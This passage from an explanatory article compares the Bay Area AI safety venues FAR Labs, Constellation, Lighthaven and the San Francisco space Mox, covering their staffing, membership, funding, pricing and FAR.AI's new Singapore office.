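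The management has changed more. Ben Goldhaber was director of FAR Labs in 2024, but *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, an undated and apparently older team page, lists only a manager for the space, Jessica Lim. In September 2025 FAR.AI was taking applications for the manager's job, at $90,000 to $125,000 a year. According to the advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, the manager gives tours, settles in new members, orders food, deals with cleaners and rearranges the office as the membership changes. A separate community manager shares the work on events. Liz Ibarra, now the manager, previously supported workplace programs at OpenAI and Google, according to the staff page *Liz Ibarra*.

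The advertisement mentions programs and events, but not the training in research and management skills that FAR.AI planned in 2023. FAR Labs still organizes discussions. FAR Labs and the Ai Salon, which runs small group conversations, have held one on how AI safety is funded and tried out another on communication gaps in the field.

### Who works there now

FAR.AI wrote in the 2025 advertisement that "over 40 researchers, practitioners, and safety advocates" worked at FAR Labs. That was about the same number as in December 2023, when FAR Labs had around 40 members, although FAR.AI's own staff had grown from about a dozen to more than 30.

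The simplest explanation is that FAR.AI wanted an office of this size. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* set a target of 40 to 50 members, and membership has apparently stayed within that range since. The space may also be full, though FAR.AI still invites applications from individuals and organizations and offers free four-week visits, which suggests it has spare desks. Or the "over 40" figure may be out of date, since FAR.AI has reused descriptions of FAR Labs before. It does not seem to have published a count from 2026.

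The mix of members could also have changed while the total stayed stable. If FAR.AI counts its own Berkeley staff as members, and that staff grew with the organization, other organizations must have lost desks. FAR.AI has not said how many of its employees work in Berkeley, so this is only a possibility.

*Programs* lists only one member organization, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that makes tools for forecasting and estimation. The page calls Coefficient Giving by its new name, so FAR.AI must have edited it since late 2025. QURI is therefore probably a recent member, though not necessarily a current one. The list may be incomplete, and another version of *Programs* has no list.

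It is unclear whether AI Impacts and MATS are still at FAR Labs. *What's New at FAR.AI* named both as residents in December 2023, but neither *Programs* nor the 2025 advertisement mentions them. MATS was running programs at Lighthaven by 2025, but it may still have had a few desks at FAR Labs, since it had scholars in several places at once in 2024.

### Constellation

Austin Chen, who runs the grantmaker Manifund, sorted the Bay Area's shared spaces into four kinds in the talk notes *Thoughts on running an office & community space in San Francisco*. FAR Labs was Chen's example of coworking, Constellation of an office and Lighthaven of an events venue. The fourth kind was a community space, such as SF Commons in San Francisco. Chen called these "spectrums", so a space could presumably fit several kinds to some degree.

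The Constellation Institute, the nonprofit that runs the Constellation office, now also trains newcomers, helps founders start organizations and briefs senior decision-makers on AI risk. It lists 33 staff, led by interim chief executive Nicole Ross. Only four, including an executive chef, work in site operations. Others help run fellowships, including ones for Anthropic and OpenAI.

People and organizations can join Constellation in several ways. The Astra Fellowship pairs new researchers with senior advisers and pays their costs. An incubator gives new organizations office space and operational help, and a three-month residency for generalists began in summer 2026. Constellation also offers ongoing access to "select individuals and teams", who are charged fees according to its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, which seems to be an older description.

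Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* is the closest equivalent to a free visit to FAR Labs, and it is much more generous. It covers travel, housing, meals and a desk for three to six months, but not a stipend, for people who already work full-time on AI safety. Fellows must apply for a quarterly cohort, are generally expected to come in at least three days a week, and can take part for at most six months in any two years. A researcher who wants a funded stay in Berkeley would probably try Constellation first. Someone who wants to visit for two weeks, or who needs a desk for several years and can pay for it, has more reason to ask FAR Labs.

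Constellation is also much bigger. In a call for visiting fellows, it said that it hosted over 100 people a week from dozens of organizations. Its job advertisement for a *Senior Business Operations Generalist* has the same sentence with 250 in place of 100. Someone evidently updated the number, so the growth is probably real, though the advertisement is the only source for the higher figure. Constellation counts everyone who comes in during a week, while FAR.AI counts people who work from its space, so the actual difference in size may be smaller than the difference between their figures.

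A larger office may help with the problem Ben Pace saw at the Lightcone Offices, where few people started new projects together. Forty people can form 780 pairs, and 250 people can form 31,125. Most pairs will never have a serious conversation, but a researcher with an unusual interest is more likely to find someone who shares it in the larger group.

Constellation says on its website that "some papers only exist because their authors met at Constellation", and features four papers, including *Subliminal Learning* and *Persona Vectors*, without saying which of them began that way. This is promotional, but more specific than any claim FAR.AI has made for FAR Labs. It is also some evidence against Pace's view that joint projects come mainly from people with a long history together. Constellation's fellowships may have led to more of these collaborations than its office space did, since they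 bring in people who are looking for collaborators.

### Lighthaven

Chen's label fits Lighthaven best. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in its December 2025 fundraising post that outside organizations had run almost all of that year's events at the campus, which covers about 30,000 square feet. Lightcone ran two itself: LessOnline, a conference for bloggers that drew more than 600 people, and Inkhaven, a November residency where 41 paying writers had to publish something every day.

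Some of the outside programs overlap with what FAR Labs and Constellation do. For BlueDot's *Context Week* (2026), 24 people stayed at Lighthaven for four days around the start of September to read and argue about AI risk and plan their careers. The event resembled the short workshop Pace had wanted for newcomers.

Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million in 2025, or 89 percent of the roughly $3.6 million it spent, which included $1 million in mortgage interest. FAR Labs' users covered at most 38 percent of its costs in 2024, not counting FAR.AI's own use of the space. The gap may be partly because event organizers with conference budgets can pay more than independent researchers living on grants.

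Lightcone as a whole still depends on donations. In that post, Oliver Habryka warned that it would probably shut down and begin selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. One donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure shows $1,458,355, slightly more than that, and donors could also give in other ways. Lighthaven was still holding events in September 2026.

FAR.AI has kept the support of the field's largest funder, while Lightcone, which closed its office partly out of distrust of its own community, now relies on customers and private donors. Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving appeared to have a blacklist that kept it from recommending grants to Lightcone. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone there, gave a milder account, in which Good Ventures had decided to leave the broad area of Lightcone's work before the evaluators reached a decision. Good Ventures also funded the 2024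 grant for FAR Labs.

Thornton (2026), in *Public hands*, gives one outsider's hostile impression of an evening at Lighthaven among people enjoying "the world they have created for themselves". Thornton had gone along with a friend for "anthropology".

### The three side by side

| | FAR Labs | Constellation | Lighthaven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | FAR.AI | Constellation Institute | Lightcone Infrastructure |
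| Main use | Long-term desks | Desks, fellowships and support for new organizations | Conferences and residential programs |
| Known users | FAR.AI, QURI | Fellows and dozens of organizations | Mostly outside event organizers |
| Size | Over 40 people (2025) | Over 250 people a week | About 30,000 square feet |
| Admission | Application, for people in AI safety | Application to a program, or selection as a hosted team | Booking a venue or attending an event |
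| Price | Free for four weeks, then dues | Free for visiting fellows, fees for some others | Event and program fees |
| Money from elsewhere | Coefficient Giving | Not stated on its program pages | Donations, including from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Chen's classification fits FAR Labs fairly well, but FAR Labs is partly a coworking space and partly the office of FAR.AI, a research organization with a large staff in the building. Constellation and Lighthaven do not have a comparable in-house research team. FAR Labs' members can talk to technical researchers every day, but FAR.AI may eventually need their desks for its own staff.

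### The wrong side of the bay?

Chen also argued in the notes that such a space should be in San Francisco, because the AI companies and tech start-ups are there and "people don't want to go across the bridge". Chen thought the city's effective altruism scene was surprisingly weak compared with those of London and New York, and admitted that living in San Francisco was a personal reason.

Manifund's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025) turned this into a plan. It called Constellation, FAR Labs and Lighthaven "fantastic" for building a community, but said that the most advanced AI development happens across the bay, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Manifund was negotiating a one-year lease on 20,000 square feet on Mission Street. The previous tenant had run a profitable coworking space for AI start-ups there, but gave it up because the business could not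 grow large enough for venture investors. That precedent is useful because FAR Labs has not broken even, though start-ups can probably pay more than safety researchers.

The space opened as Mox, and by October 2025 it was offering two free visits a month to staff of partner organizations, including FAR.AI, Redwood Research and Lightcone. The offer was meant for people who work elsewhere and sometimes need a desk in San Francisco, or who want company on evenings and weekends. Berkeley's organizations seem to have treated Mox as a convenience for days in the city rather than as a reason to move. Mox also competes with Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which offers projects in San Francisco office space, grants and computing power.

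The main reason to be in Berkeley is that other safety researchers are already there. The University of California's Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) has worked on AI safety since 2016, and its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, advises FAR.AI. Constellation and Lighthaven draw many more people. Berkeley also hosts conferences. At Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* (2026), people from different fields spent three days in October discussing the biggest disputes about AI. Manifund held Manifest, its forecasting conference, at Lighthaven.

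Chen is right that the bridge puts people off, but how much this matters depends on whom a space is for. An engineer at Anthropic already has colleagues and a desk, so a space meant to influence such people should probably be near them. FAR.AI set up FAR Labs for independent researchers and those at small nonprofits, who most need each other. Some company researchers do make the trip. Sam Marks of Anthropic, quoted on Constellation's website, called talking to safety researchers there essential to forming his views.

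FAR.AI already holds some of its workshops in San Francisco. It tests AI companies' models, so it has good reason to meet their staff near their offices, and it can do that without moving its own office out of Berkeley.

### Singapore and the end of the 2024 grant

On July 30, 2026, FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States. The press release *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) calls the office its "Asia Center of Excellence". FAR.AI is working there with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, to test how persuasive chatbots can be and how this might affect vulnerable users. It has also worked with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on the security of AI agents and has research ties with the National University of Singapore.

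The announcement does not mention FAR Labs or offer desks to other organizations, so the new office looks like a base for FAR.AI's own work rather than a second coworking space. It also does not state how many people will work there. If some of the researchers FAR.AI planned to hire in 2026 go to Singapore, FAR.AI will need less space in Berkeley, but there is no evidence yet that the new office has affected FAR Labs.

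The three-year grant for FAR Labs dates from April 2024 and should run out around spring 2027. Spread evenly, it provides about half as much per year as the space and its programs cost in 2024. Neither of Coefficient Giving's two large grants to FAR.AI in 2025 was specifically for the office, and there is no public sign of a renewal so far.

FAR.AI may not need one, since the grant is small next to its newer funding, and it has said some of that funding will help FAR Labs. If FAR.AI had to replace the grant with dues alone, it would need about $14,000 more a year from each of 40 members, or more if its own staff fill many of the desks.
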